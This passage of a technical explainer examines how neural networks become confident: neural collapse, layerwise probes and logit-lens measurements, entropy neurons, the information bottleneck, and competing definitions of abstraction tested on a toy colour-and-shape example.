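In both cases, the last-layer representations first formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. After training accuracy reached 100%, they moved towards five or twenty clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But the original classes remained visible inside the coarse clusters, even after 1,000 epochs. To measure how much of the original information was left, Yang and colleagues used an unsupervised method to divide each of the five clusters in two, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It classified over 93% of test images into the correct original class, about as well as a network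 trained on all ten labels. (The method did need to know that each label covered two classes, and the researchers matched groups to class names in whichever way scored best.)

The network distinguished airplanes from dogs, although it didn't need to do so to rule out four of the five labels. This is some evidence for the abstraction account, but it is fairly weak. Airplanes and dogs have so little in common that the easiest way to recognise "airplane or dog" may be to detect each separately, and a patchwork of rules would also do that. When Yang and colleagues used the official groups of similar classes in CIFAR-100, the separation was less clean. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, although both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. The hidden structure also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

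The fine version combines real and random labels in one task. Nothing in a picture of a cat indicates which half of the cats it belongs to, so the best prediction for a new picture is 50% for each half. Yet the network learned the assigned half for every training image, and the loss then rewarded greater confidence in these effectively random labels. The network's confidence on the training images therefore doesn't show whether a distinction is real or arbitrary.

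### When the context does not fix the next token

Language models violate the usual conditions for neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four: the classes must outnumber the dimensions of the representation by at most one, they must be equally common, similar inputs must have the same label, and training must continue well after the error reaches zero. A language model's classes are its tokens, which far outnumber the dimensions and vary widely in frequency, and developers rarely train on the same text more than a few times.

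The same context can also have several continuations. Wu and Papyan trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories in which over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time". A comma follows in three-quarters of those cases, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns the comma a probability of 75%.

Their 230 models, with between 3 million and 205 million parameters, nevertheless moved part of the way towards collapse as they became larger and trained for longer. Contexts with the same next token had more similar representations, the averages for different tokens spread out more evenly, and the nearest-centre rule agreed with the model's prediction more often. Self-duality did not develop with scale. Most of these measures also correlated with validation loss among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data. Size therefore cannot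 explain this correlation, but the result does not establish that collapse causes better predictions.

Ambiguity occurs mostly in short contexts. A context of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice, so the training data give it only one continuation, just as an image has only one label. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines how language models learn relations of meaning from such data. In its simplest artificial language, an input consists of an identification number, a colour word and a shape word, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, here "red circle". The labels don't indicate that "red circle" is closer in meaning to "red square" than to "blue star".

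After 30 epochs of training, the transformers (the architecture behind most language models) nevertheless represented inputs that shared a colour or shape as more alike. By epoch 10,000, this structure had weakened and the representations had moved towards equal spacing, especially in the largest models. In two more complex languages, the structure also peaked early and then declined, but it collapsed less completely. A much simpler model, which has few layers and no attention and ignores word order, showed the same rise and decline. So in this task at least, grouping by meaning does not depend on having many layers.

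Zhao and colleagues think this explains why Yang and colleagues saw networks reflect the structure of the inputs first and the labels later. But in the coarse CIFAR-10 networks, some of the input structure remained after 1,000 epochs, so it may not always disappear. This question may not matter much for large language models, which usually see most of their text only once. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to that kind of training.

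### Changing the targets

If near-certainty comes from targets of 1 and 0, different targets should produce different confidence. *Label smoothing* takes a small share ε of the target away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each wrong class has a target of 0.01. The gradient pᵢ − tᵢ is now zero when the correct logit leads the others by

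ln(0.91 / 0.01) ≈ 4.5

Any larger gap raises the loss, so a network that fits its training set perfectly should settle at 91% confidence instead of approaching 100%. It can still give the same top answers. The loss would no longer push the logits to grow without limit, but this would not guarantee calibration. For example, if the network classified 97% of new images correctly, 91% confidence would be too low.

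Smoothing also lowers the target by the same amount for a sharp photograph and a blurred one, and treats a wolf and a bus as equally plausible alternatives to a Samoyed. The human judgements that Peterson and colleagues collected avoid both problems, because they spread the target only where people disagreed, and only over the classes they chose. Training on these judgements lowered confidence, mainly for wrong answers, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

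*Label curation*, finding and correcting wrong labels, should have a different effect. Zhang and colleagues did roughly the reverse, replacing a growing share of CIFAR-10's labels with random ones. If they redrew 20% of the labels at random, 82% would be correct, because some random labels are right by chance. A network that relied only on general properties of the classes would then do best to be 82% confident. Instead, the networks fitted every training label at every level of corruption, so the loss rewarded larger logits for the false labels too. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. For networks large enough to memorise wrong labels, correcting those labels should therefore make near-certain answers right more often, without necessarily making the outputs less peaked.

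## At what depth does the answer become clear?

If a network reaches its answer by repeated narrowing, the class should become steadily easier to identify with each layer. Researchers can check this by recording the representation at every layer of a trained network. Some measurements show steady progress, while others show almost none until the last few layers. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers measured different things.

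### Reading the class from each layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer. The probe for a layer with representation h computes softmax(Wh + b), and training it changes only W and b, not the network. Later layers can't add information about the class, so if probes become more accurate with depth, the information is taking a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

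One study placed a probe after each of the 16 blocks (groups of layers with a skip connection around them) in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. To keep the probes small, it pooled each channel, the output of one filter across the whole image, into a single number.

| Position | Channels | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 6% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 13% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 23% |
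| Block 10 | 1,024 | 33% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 49% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 59% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 69% |

Accuracy rose gradually but unevenly, by 17 points between blocks 1 and 8 and by 46 points between blocks 8 and 16. It increased at every block except the eighth, where it fell by one point.

The probes' accuracies are not directly comparable, because the later probes received more numbers as input. Pooling the input pixels leaves only three numbers, one per colour, so the 1% accuracy at the top of the table is weak evidence of how much information the pixels contain. But accuracy more than doubled between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of channels stayed the same, so channel count cannot explain the whole rise.

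Probe accuracy can also rise with depth in an untrained network. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights. On easy data, a rise in probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the layers have learned anything. Alain and Bengio describe the improvement in a trained network's intermediate layers as a by-product, since the loss directly promotes linear separability of the classes only at the last layer.

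### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more regular pattern. They compared how widely the representations of each class scatter with how far apart the class averages are:

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

Here S_w is the covariance of representations around their class average, S_b is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. In one dimension, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. For two equally common classes with averages at −1 and +1, D is 4 if each class has a standard deviation of 2, and 0.25 if each has a standard deviation of 0.5. He and Su call D the *separation fuzziness*.

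In nine fully connected networks trained on images of clothing, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness. The fuzziness halved every 3.45 layers, and about 2% of the initial amount was left after 19 layers. In all nine networks, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.

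This is close to what repeated narrowing predicts, but stacking layers alone does not produce it. Before training, fuzziness can increase with depth. The early layers learn to reduce it first, and the later ones catch up. In the 20-layer network, the pattern began to emerge at epoch 100 and became clearer up to epoch 600. He and Su measured the pattern on training images. It did not appear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples. In residual networks, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. It did not appear to hold for BERT, a language model.

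He and Su suggest that equal factors might be useful because they make a network more robust to disturbances. If two layers multiply fuzziness by a and b, and a disturbance adds a small ε to each factor, the product changes by about (a + b)ε. To reduce fuzziness to a quarter, a network could use factors of 0.5 and 0.5, for a change of ε, or 0.25 and 1, for 1.25ε. For any given product, equal factors give the smallest change. This doesn't explain why training would produce equal factors, and He and Su leave that mechanism open.

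### A dimension that seems to rise and then fall

Narrowing might also show up as a fall in *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a representation among the others. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it.

A common estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each representation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like rᵈ, so when d is large, the second neighbour is only slightly further away than the first. The estimate is

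d ≈ 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁)

An average logarithm of 0.1 gives 10 dimensions, and one of 0.01 gives 100.

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) found that the estimated intrinsic dimension first rises across the layers of a trained image network and then falls towards the output. Its value in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on test images. Neither result appeared in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels, so both results depend on learning something that generalises.

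The rise in estimated dimension conflicts with any simple account of narrowing, but the true dimension may not be rising. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor. The usual components of a network satisfy this condition. The argument resembles the data-processing inequality, with dimension in place of information. The estimates rise even for images of a single ImageNet class, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension.

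Cagnetta and colleagues suggest how the error could arise. Suppose that points lie on a flat sheet that is enormously longer than it is wide. With a limited number of points, the nearest neighbours all lie along its length, so the estimated dimension is close to 1 instead of 2. If a layer shrinks the length, the estimator can detect the width, and the estimate rises even though the sheet always had two dimensions. In networks trained on their artificial hierarchical data, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

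Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise and fall with a measure of how evenly the variance of the representations is spread over different directions. On this reading, early layers spread the variance out and later layers concentrate it again. The late fall is still consistent with a narrowing of possibilities, but the curve as a whole no longer describes how many remain.

### Class clusters near the output

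In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020) took 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and found each image's 30 nearest neighbours in different layers of a 152-layer ResNet. If the images were arranged at random, about 0.3% of an image's neighbours would share its class. The share was still only 10% at layer 142, but it reached 72% by the end of the network.

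Each image's nearest neighbours changed slowly through most of the network, with adjacent layers sharing about 95% of them. At layer 142, the overlap suddenly dropped to 55%. By layer 151, some images had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others still had almost none. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which ordered clusters form within a disordered liquid. They also found sudden changes in the late layers of other ResNets and of three other families of convolutional networks.

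The first layers removed any grouping among the raw images. By layer 34, a few images, mostly simple ones such as blobs on plain backgrounds, had become neighbours of a large share of the others. The most frequent one appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2022, reports that the images formed two clusters, animals and objects, at layer 97, and that clusters for single classes emerged only around layer 140.

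This order fits both accounts. Separating animals from objects rules out about half of the classes at once, as elimination would. A layer that groups Samoyeds with beetles and apart from teapots also seems to represent something like "animal", although it might be responding to grass and water in the background. Related classes remained close together in the output, so this network had not reached the even spacing of full neural collapse.

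The late jump does not occur in all deep networks. Doimo found a similar hierarchy in a Vision Transformer, but the clusters developed more gradually and were already present in the middle of the network. In Image GPT, which learns to generate images without class labels, he found that images of the same class were neighbours in the middle layers. The depth at which classes become clear therefore seems to depend on both the architecture and the output the network has to produce.

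### How steady progress can look sudden

A constant improvement on one measure can produce a jump on another. Suppose that the representations in each class scatter randomly around their class average in a very large number of dimensions, and that the averages move apart while the scatter stays the same. With 300 classes of 300 images, a normal approximation gives:

| Fuzziness (last row = 1) | Chance that a random image of the same class is nearer than one of another class | Share of 30 nearest neighbours in the same class |
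|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 64% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% |
| 2 | 92% | 54% |
| 1 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Fuzziness halves in every row, but nearly all of the change in the last column happens in the final two steps. Each image has only 299 others in its own class, compared with 89,700 in other classes. Images from its own class can fill its 30 nearest neighbours only when almost every image from other classes is further away.

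A probe can give weight to the few directions that separate the classes and ignore the rest, whereas the distance used to find neighbours counts every direction. Block 13 of the 50-layer ResNet and layer 142 of the 152-layer one both end the fourth stage of the architecture. There, Alain and Bengio's probe was already right 49% of the time, while only 10% of neighbours in Doimo and colleagues' network shared a class. This comparison is rough because the networks and the number of classes differ, but it suggests that much of the class information was available well before the clusters formed.

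The jump may still be real. At He and Su's rate, the simple model would still spread the rise from 8% to 54% over three or four layers, and nobody has shown that the 152-layer ResNet follows their law. The feature maps also shrink for the last time just after layer 142, so the network's design may partly determine where the jump occurs.

None of these measures captures confidence directly. Wang and Chen (2019), in *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis*, came closer to doing so by applying a softmax to the activations of each fully connected layer in small image classifiers. The entropy fell with depth, but this softmax divides probability among hidden units, not classes, so low entropy means only that a few units dominate. Of the three CIFAR networks whose entropy fell, the one with the most fully connected layers was the least accurate.

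### Reading a language model's answer early

In a language model, researchers can ask what an intermediate layer would predict. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, which keeps the same number of dimensions throughout. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to this vector at an earlier layer l:

p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W · norm(h⁽ˡ⁾))

The function norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and W has one row of weights for each token. At the last layer, the result is the model's real output. At earlier layers, it is the output the model would give if it skipped the remaining layers.

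In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) used the logit lens on six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters to find the *settling layer* of each generated token. This is the earliest layer after which the top prediction no longer changes. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median token settled at about the 21st of 24 layers.

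Llama was the only model in the group without post-training, but this may not be why its tokens settled earliest. In one run of 2,048 tokens, it fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model may well settle on it sooner. The definition of settling also skews the results towards late layers. If the token the model eventually outputs ranks first at every layer from 10 onwards except layer 30, where it ranks second, the settling layer is 31.

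Other measurements in the same models changed earlier or more smoothly. The difference between each layer's distribution and the final one decreased gradually with depth. Entropy first rose and then fell, and it fell around the middle of the network, before the top token settled. (Hu calculated entropy over only the 256 most probable tokens, which caps it at 8 bits. An even spread over Llama's whole vocabulary would have about 17.)

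The models seem to narrow the candidate tokens to a few before settling on one in later layers. This fits elimination if the final token is already among those few when entropy falls. If it often appears among them only afterwards, the later layers are replacing candidates as well as removing them. Entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the distribution can be just as concentrated on tokens that later layers discard.

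*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. In the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the logit-lens entropy fell below 2.5 nats (natural-log units) by layer 10, equivalent to an even choice among about 12 tokens. In the reinforcement-trained version, it stayed above 5 nats, or about 148 tokens, until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same pattern.

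They also tested whether a late fall in entropy is associated with correct answers within a single base model. For each token in a solution, they found the first tested layer with an entropy of at most 0.25 nats, roughly a 93/7 split between two tokens, and averaged these depths. Across 8,000 solutions to 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the earliest falls to 41% in the group with the latest. The measure was a weak test of individual solutions, ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

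### When the output step cannot read a layer

Meng and colleagues describe the longer period of high entropy as a deliberation phase. But high entropy under the logit lens may mean only that the output step cannot decode what the layer contains.

Suppose a model has to choose between "Paris" and "Rome", and its output step uses the first coordinate of a vector as the logit for Paris and its negative as the logit for Rome. A middle layer might store the choice in the second coordinate, as (0, 5) for Paris and (0, −5) for Rome. The logit lens then gives both cities 50%, the highest entropy possible with two options, although the vector already determines the answer. If a later layer swaps the coordinates of the Paris vector, the logits become 5 and −5 and Paris gets 99.995%, even though only the format has changed.

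The *tuned lens*, which Meng and colleagues credit to Belrose and colleagues (2023), is meant to correct for this. It adds a small translator to each layer that computes Ah + b before the usual output step. Researchers keep the model fixed and train A and b so that the resulting distribution matches the model's final one. In the example, the translator would learn to swap the coordinates and would give Paris a probability of nearly 100% at the middle layer.

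The translator can also err in the opposite direction, making the answer appear too early. It is trained to predict the final output, so it may use information that the model itself has not yet combined.

Hu used the logit lens, as did Meng and colleagues. Reinforcement learning could have delayed the model's decision, or it could have changed how the middle layers store a decision made just as early. Fitting a tuned lens separately to each version of the model would help to tell these apart. If the difference in entropy then largely disappeared, a change in how the decision is stored would be the better explanation.

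### Neurons that adjust confidence

A model can also change its confidence without changing its answer. Stolfo and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), studied *entropy neurons*, which have little direct effect on the logits because they mostly write to directions that the output step barely uses. But they make the residual-stream vector longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in it.

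Suppose the readable part of a vector has length 1. An entropy neuron adds a part of length 1.73 at a right angle to it, which brings the total length to 2. Normalisation then makes the readable part half as long as it would be without the neuron, which halves every logit. This is temperature scaling with T = 2, as in the Samoyed example, except that the neuron can apply a different T to each token.

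To test this explanation, the researchers removed a neuron's contribution and compared the effect with and without the resulting change in normalisation. One of their examples is a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model.

*Token frequency neurons* instead move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. The researchers observed that a model's output tends to be closer to those frequencies when the model is less confident. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose outputs drifted towards the class frequencies on unfamiliar inputs.

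Confidence and content are less cleanly separated here, because a shift towards common tokens can change the tokens' order. If a rare word leads a word 100 times as common by one logit, adding 0.3 times the logarithm of each word's frequency raises the common word by about 1.4 logits relative to the rare one and puts it ahead.

The examples include GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, which are far smaller than the models Hu tested, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Where such neurons operate, though, confidence can change without the model ruling anything out or forming a new abstraction.

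The logit lens normalises the vector at every layer, so a large component that the output step doesn't use also shrinks the logits and raises the entropy at intermediate layers. This doesn't affect the settling layer, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which token is on top.

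## What would count as an abstraction?

A probe can show that a layer contains the answer without showing that it represents anything more general. To test the abstraction account, we need a definition of abstraction that an accurate classifier could fail to meet. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and a very small example shows how much they differ.

### Four objects in two layouts

Suppose that a network receives photographs of objects that are red or blue and square or circular, and has to name the combination, such as "red square". *How are linear representations learned* uses these two properties to study how abstraction develops during training. To keep things simple, assume that the last hidden layer gives every photograph of the same kind of object the same representation. Two possible layouts are:

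| Object | One-hot layout | Grid layout |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (+1, +1) |
| Red circle | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, +1) |
| Blue square | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (+1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The one-hot layout has a separate unit for each object. In the grid layout, the first number encodes shape and the second encodes colour.

Either layout can produce a near-certain, correct answer. If the output step multiplies the one-hot numbers by 10, the correct logit is 10 and the others are 0, so the confidence is 99.99%. If each class's weights in the grid are five times its coordinates, the correct logit is again 10, the two objects that share one property with the right answer get 0, and the opposite object gets −10, so the confidence is still 99.99%. We therefore can't tell which layout a network uses from its certainty or from how perfectly it separates the classes.

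### Ignoring what does not matter

The oldest of these ideas is invariance, which Bengio and colleagues associate with abstract concepts. The test is to change something irrelevant, such as an object's position, and measure how much the representation changes. Both layouts pass this test perfectly because all red squares have the same representation.

But a function that ignores its input is also perfectly invariant. Requiring accuracy as well rules out that function but makes the test too easy, because an accurate classifier's top answer necessarily stays the same when a change to the input doesn't affect the class.

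Bengio and colleagues also point out that it is often hard to know in advance which variations will matter, especially if several tasks will use the same features. For example, a layer that ignores colour is no use for a later task of sorting by colour. They conclude that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as practical.

Bengio and colleagues contrast one-hot codes with *distributed* ones, in which several features can vary independently. To cover every combination of twenty yes-or-no properties, a one-hot layout would need over a million units, while a distributed layout such as the grid would need twenty. This is a reason to expect distributed codes when there are many combinations, but a network with only a thousand classes can have one unit per class.

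### Keeping what predicts the answer

The *information bottleneck* defines a good representation as a compressed summary of the input that keeps what predicts the target. For an input X, a target Y and a representation T, the aim is to minimise

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth relative to a bit of compression. If the four objects are equally common and the target is shape alone, a T that records both properties has I(X; T) = 2 bits and I(T; Y) = 1 bit. With β = 2, its score is 0. A T that records only shape scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is better, and a constant T scores 0.

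*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) proposed that training does this compression by itself. The networks had up to seven hidden layers and used tanh-type units, whose outputs level off at both ends. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 bits. The rule that set the labels sorted these into 64 groups of equivalent patterns, so an ideal summary of an input would need at most 6 bits.

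Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked I(X; T) and I(T; Y) for every layer during training and described two phases. In a short *fitting* phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer *compression* phase, they lost information about the input. The researchers attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

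Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that none of this holds in general. They objected mainly to how the information was measured. A network without internal noise computes its activations exactly, so I(X; T) is usually infinite for continuous inputs. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin. The result depends on the choice of bins, which are not part of the network.

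Binning can make a single tanh unit appear to compress its input. With 30 bins, the two outermost contain every activation beyond about ±0.93, which tanh reaches when its weighted input is about ±1.7. For normally distributed inputs, 9% of activations fall in those two bins when the weight is 1, 87% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information eventually falls towards 1 bit, although different inputs still produce different activations. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, and its measured information keeps rising as the weight grows.

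Saxe and colleagues found the same contrast in whole networks. They reproduced the compression phase with tanh but not with ReLU. Training on all the examples at once, instead of in random batches, gave comparable compression, so the randomness was not the main cause. Some networks generalised without compressing, and others did the reverse.

The dispute then turned to how to measure mutual information. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a response claiming that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Saxe and colleagues had also tried two estimators that do not use bins and got similar results, and they argued that even with a better estimator, one would still have to assume some noise. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) disagrees with Saxe and colleagues.

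Later work makes a general compression phase look unlikely. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, reports that ReLU networks do compress when training penalises large weights, that a different penalty stops noisy tanh networks from compressing, and that a badly overfitted network can compress. According to *Information Bottleneck*, Schwartz-Ziv himself, working with Alemi, saw no compression phase in infinitely wide networks, where the calculation is feasible. There is better support for the narrower claim that hidden layers lose information about inputs irrelevant to the task. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with some irrelevant inputs and found that the hidden layers lost information about them while fitting the labels, even though the layers' total information about the input could keep rising.

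The dispute about compression hardly matters here, though, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible recoding. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby count this as an advantage, because it makes two layers equivalent "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features of the input". A look-up table converts the one-hot layout into the grid and back, so when the target is the full name of the object, both layouts have I(X; T) = 2 bits and I(T; Y) = 2 bits, and the bottleneck does not distinguish between them. Adding noise to the representations would make distances matter, but the result would then depend on the choice of noise.

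### The same direction in every context

A definition from neuroscience does separate the two layouts. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable abstract if a linear classifier trained to read it in some conditions also works in conditions left out of training. *Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy in the left-out conditions, averaged over the possible ways of choosing them.

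Their second measure, the *parallelism score*, compares directions. For the four objects, subtract the average representation of circles from that of squares, once for each colour:

u_red = μ(red square) − μ(red circle)

u_blue = μ(blue square) − μ(blue circle)

parallelism score = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

In the one-hot layout, the two directions are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Their product is 0, so they are at right angles and the score is 0. In the grid, both are (2, 0), so the score is 1. (With unlabelled conditions, Bernardi and colleagues try every way of pairing them and keep the highest score. Here, that changes neither result.)

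Cross-condition generalisation supports the same conclusion. In the one-hot layout, a shape probe trained on the red objects subtracts the second number from the first. Both blue objects score 0, exactly on the boundary, so the probe can't distinguish their shapes. On the grid, the probe uses the first number and classifies both blue objects correctly.

An ordinary probe trained on all four objects would not reveal this difference, because it can classify shape perfectly from either layout. The one-hot layout is actually the more flexible one, since a linear classifier can separate its four points into any two pairs, such as red squares and blue circles versus red circles and blue squares. On the grid, no straight line can make that split, which is the exclusive-or problem.

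Networks don't have to choose between these extremes. Add a third coordinate to the grid, equal to k times the product of the first two. The parallelism score becomes

(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

At k = 0 this is the flat grid. At k = 1 the four points are equally far apart, just as in the one-hot layout. *How are linear representations learned* gives an approximate formula for how often a shape probe trained on red objects will fail on blue ones:

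error ≈ Φ(−r × parallelism score)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r is half the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles, divided by the noise along the probe's direction. With r = 3:

| k | Parallelism score | Probe's error on blue objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

At k = 0.5, the probe still transfers well, and a linear classifier can now also solve the exclusive-or split. Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of such distorted grids that combine generalisation with flexibility.

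The two measures can give different results. Suppose the red square is at (+1, 0), the red circle at (−1, 0), the blue square at (+4, 2) and the blue circle at (+2, 2). The shape directions are parallel, but a probe trained on the red objects puts its boundary at zero and calls both blue objects squares. The formula above avoids this by moving the boundary to the midpoint of the blue objects. Cross-condition generalisation can also fall below chance, which means the variable has the same axis but the opposite sign. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a classifier that learned to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen. When applied to the prey's position, it was correct 73% of the time for the prey the person had chosen to chase, but only 32% of the time for the prey they had not chosen.

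Bernardi and colleagues tested the measures on a network with two hidden layers, trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as above 4 or not. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could read almost any of these divisions from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the odd/even and large/small divisions generalised across digits better than they would in a random arrangement. If the researchers had relied on ordinary probes, they would have counted 35 abstractions instead of two.

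They also recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task in which the correct responses to four images changed without warning between two contexts. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a classifier could read the context about 90% of the time, but cross-condition generalisation for context was at chance. Before the image appeared, cross-condition generalisation for context was lower in all three recorded brain areas on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and mistaken trials. This suggests that the format of the information matters for behaviour, although the evidence is only correlational.

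### Changing one variable inside the network

Parallel directions can exist in a layer without affecting the output, so *causal abstraction* requires an intervention. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables, match each variable to part of the network's representation, and then change that part. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts how such changes affect the output.

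*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that solves the *hierarchical equality* task. Given two pairs of objects, the network must decide whether the relation in the first pair, "same" or "different", matches the relation in the second. A natural algorithm works out each relation and then compares them. Given AA and BC, it finds "same" and "different" and answers no. Suppose researchers replace the part of the network's representation that encodes the first relation with the corresponding part from a run in which the first pair was DE. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to yes, because both relations are now "different".

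The paper argues that this algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, but only if researchers first translate the activations into new coordinates. Trained networks tend to spread each variable over many overlapping units, so no single unit stands for "the first pair is the same".

For the four objects, the corresponding algorithm finds the shape, finds the colour and combines them. It predicts that reversing a red square's shape will change the output to "red circle". In the grid, the reversal turns (+1, +1) into (−1, +1), and the output changes as predicted, with 99.99% confidence. In the one-hot layout, the direction that best separates squares from circles overall is (1, −1, 1, −1). Reversing the red square's component along it gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The prediction fails because the output is then a three-way tie between red square, red circle and blue circle.

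The result depends on which algorithms and translations researchers allow. Another algorithm, "identify the object, then look up its name", fits both layouts. A sufficiently complicated translation could also convert the one-hot layout into the grid, reverse the shape there and convert it back. The test is informative only if the algorithm contains the general property in question and the translation is simple. Experiments on real networks face the same difficulty.

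### What matters at a distance

Wentworth defines *natural abstractions* in terms of the world rather than the network. A natural abstraction is a summary of the information about one part of a system that is relevant to parts far away from it. In a photograph of a red square, the sensor noise at one corner doesn't help predict the opposite corner, but the colour and the right angle do. Colour and shape are therefore natural abstractions. To apply the idea to a network, researchers would find which features of one region predict distant regions, then check whether the network represents them.

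This could show that a network relies on the wrong things. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that made confident predictions from 5% of an image may well fail such a check. But a network that learned only to name shapes could discard colour and still be accurate, even if colour is a very natural abstraction. The definition also barely constrains format, because the Telephone Theorem behind it doesn't restrict the size or form of the summary. The one-hot layout and the grid carry the same two bits about colour and shape, so both qualify.

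### What any accurate classifier gets for free

Applying each test to the two layouts shows which definitions could help to decide between the constraint and abstraction accounts.

| Test | One-hot layout | Grid layout | Does accuracy guarantee a pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to irrelevant detail | Pass | Pass | Yes, at the output |
| Compressed summary that predicts the label | Pass | Pass | Yes, at the output |
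| Causal abstraction, look-up algorithm | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Natural abstraction | Pass | Pass | No, but format is irrelevant |
| Cross-condition generalisation for shape | Chance | Pass | No |
| Parallelism score for shape | 0 | 1 | No |
| Causal abstraction, separate shape and colour, simple translation | Fail | Pass | No |

The first three tests cannot distinguish the accounts. If a classifier is accurate, its top answer will ignore irrelevant detail, keep what predicts the label and fit the algorithm "identify the class, then report it". This is equally true if the network reaches its answer by eliminating every other class, as the constraint account holds.

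Even the stricter tests are trivial to pass if the property is one of the network's own labels. A probe for "Samoyed" trained on the outputs for photographs with snow will work on photographs with grass if the classifier is accurate on both. Bernardi and colleagues point out that clustering is enough for cross-condition generalisation. If a layer maps all squares, red or blue, to one point and all circles to another, a shape probe transfers perfectly between colours, but the layer encodes only shape. A convincing test needs a property that cuts across the labels, such as "pointed ears" in a network that only names breeds.

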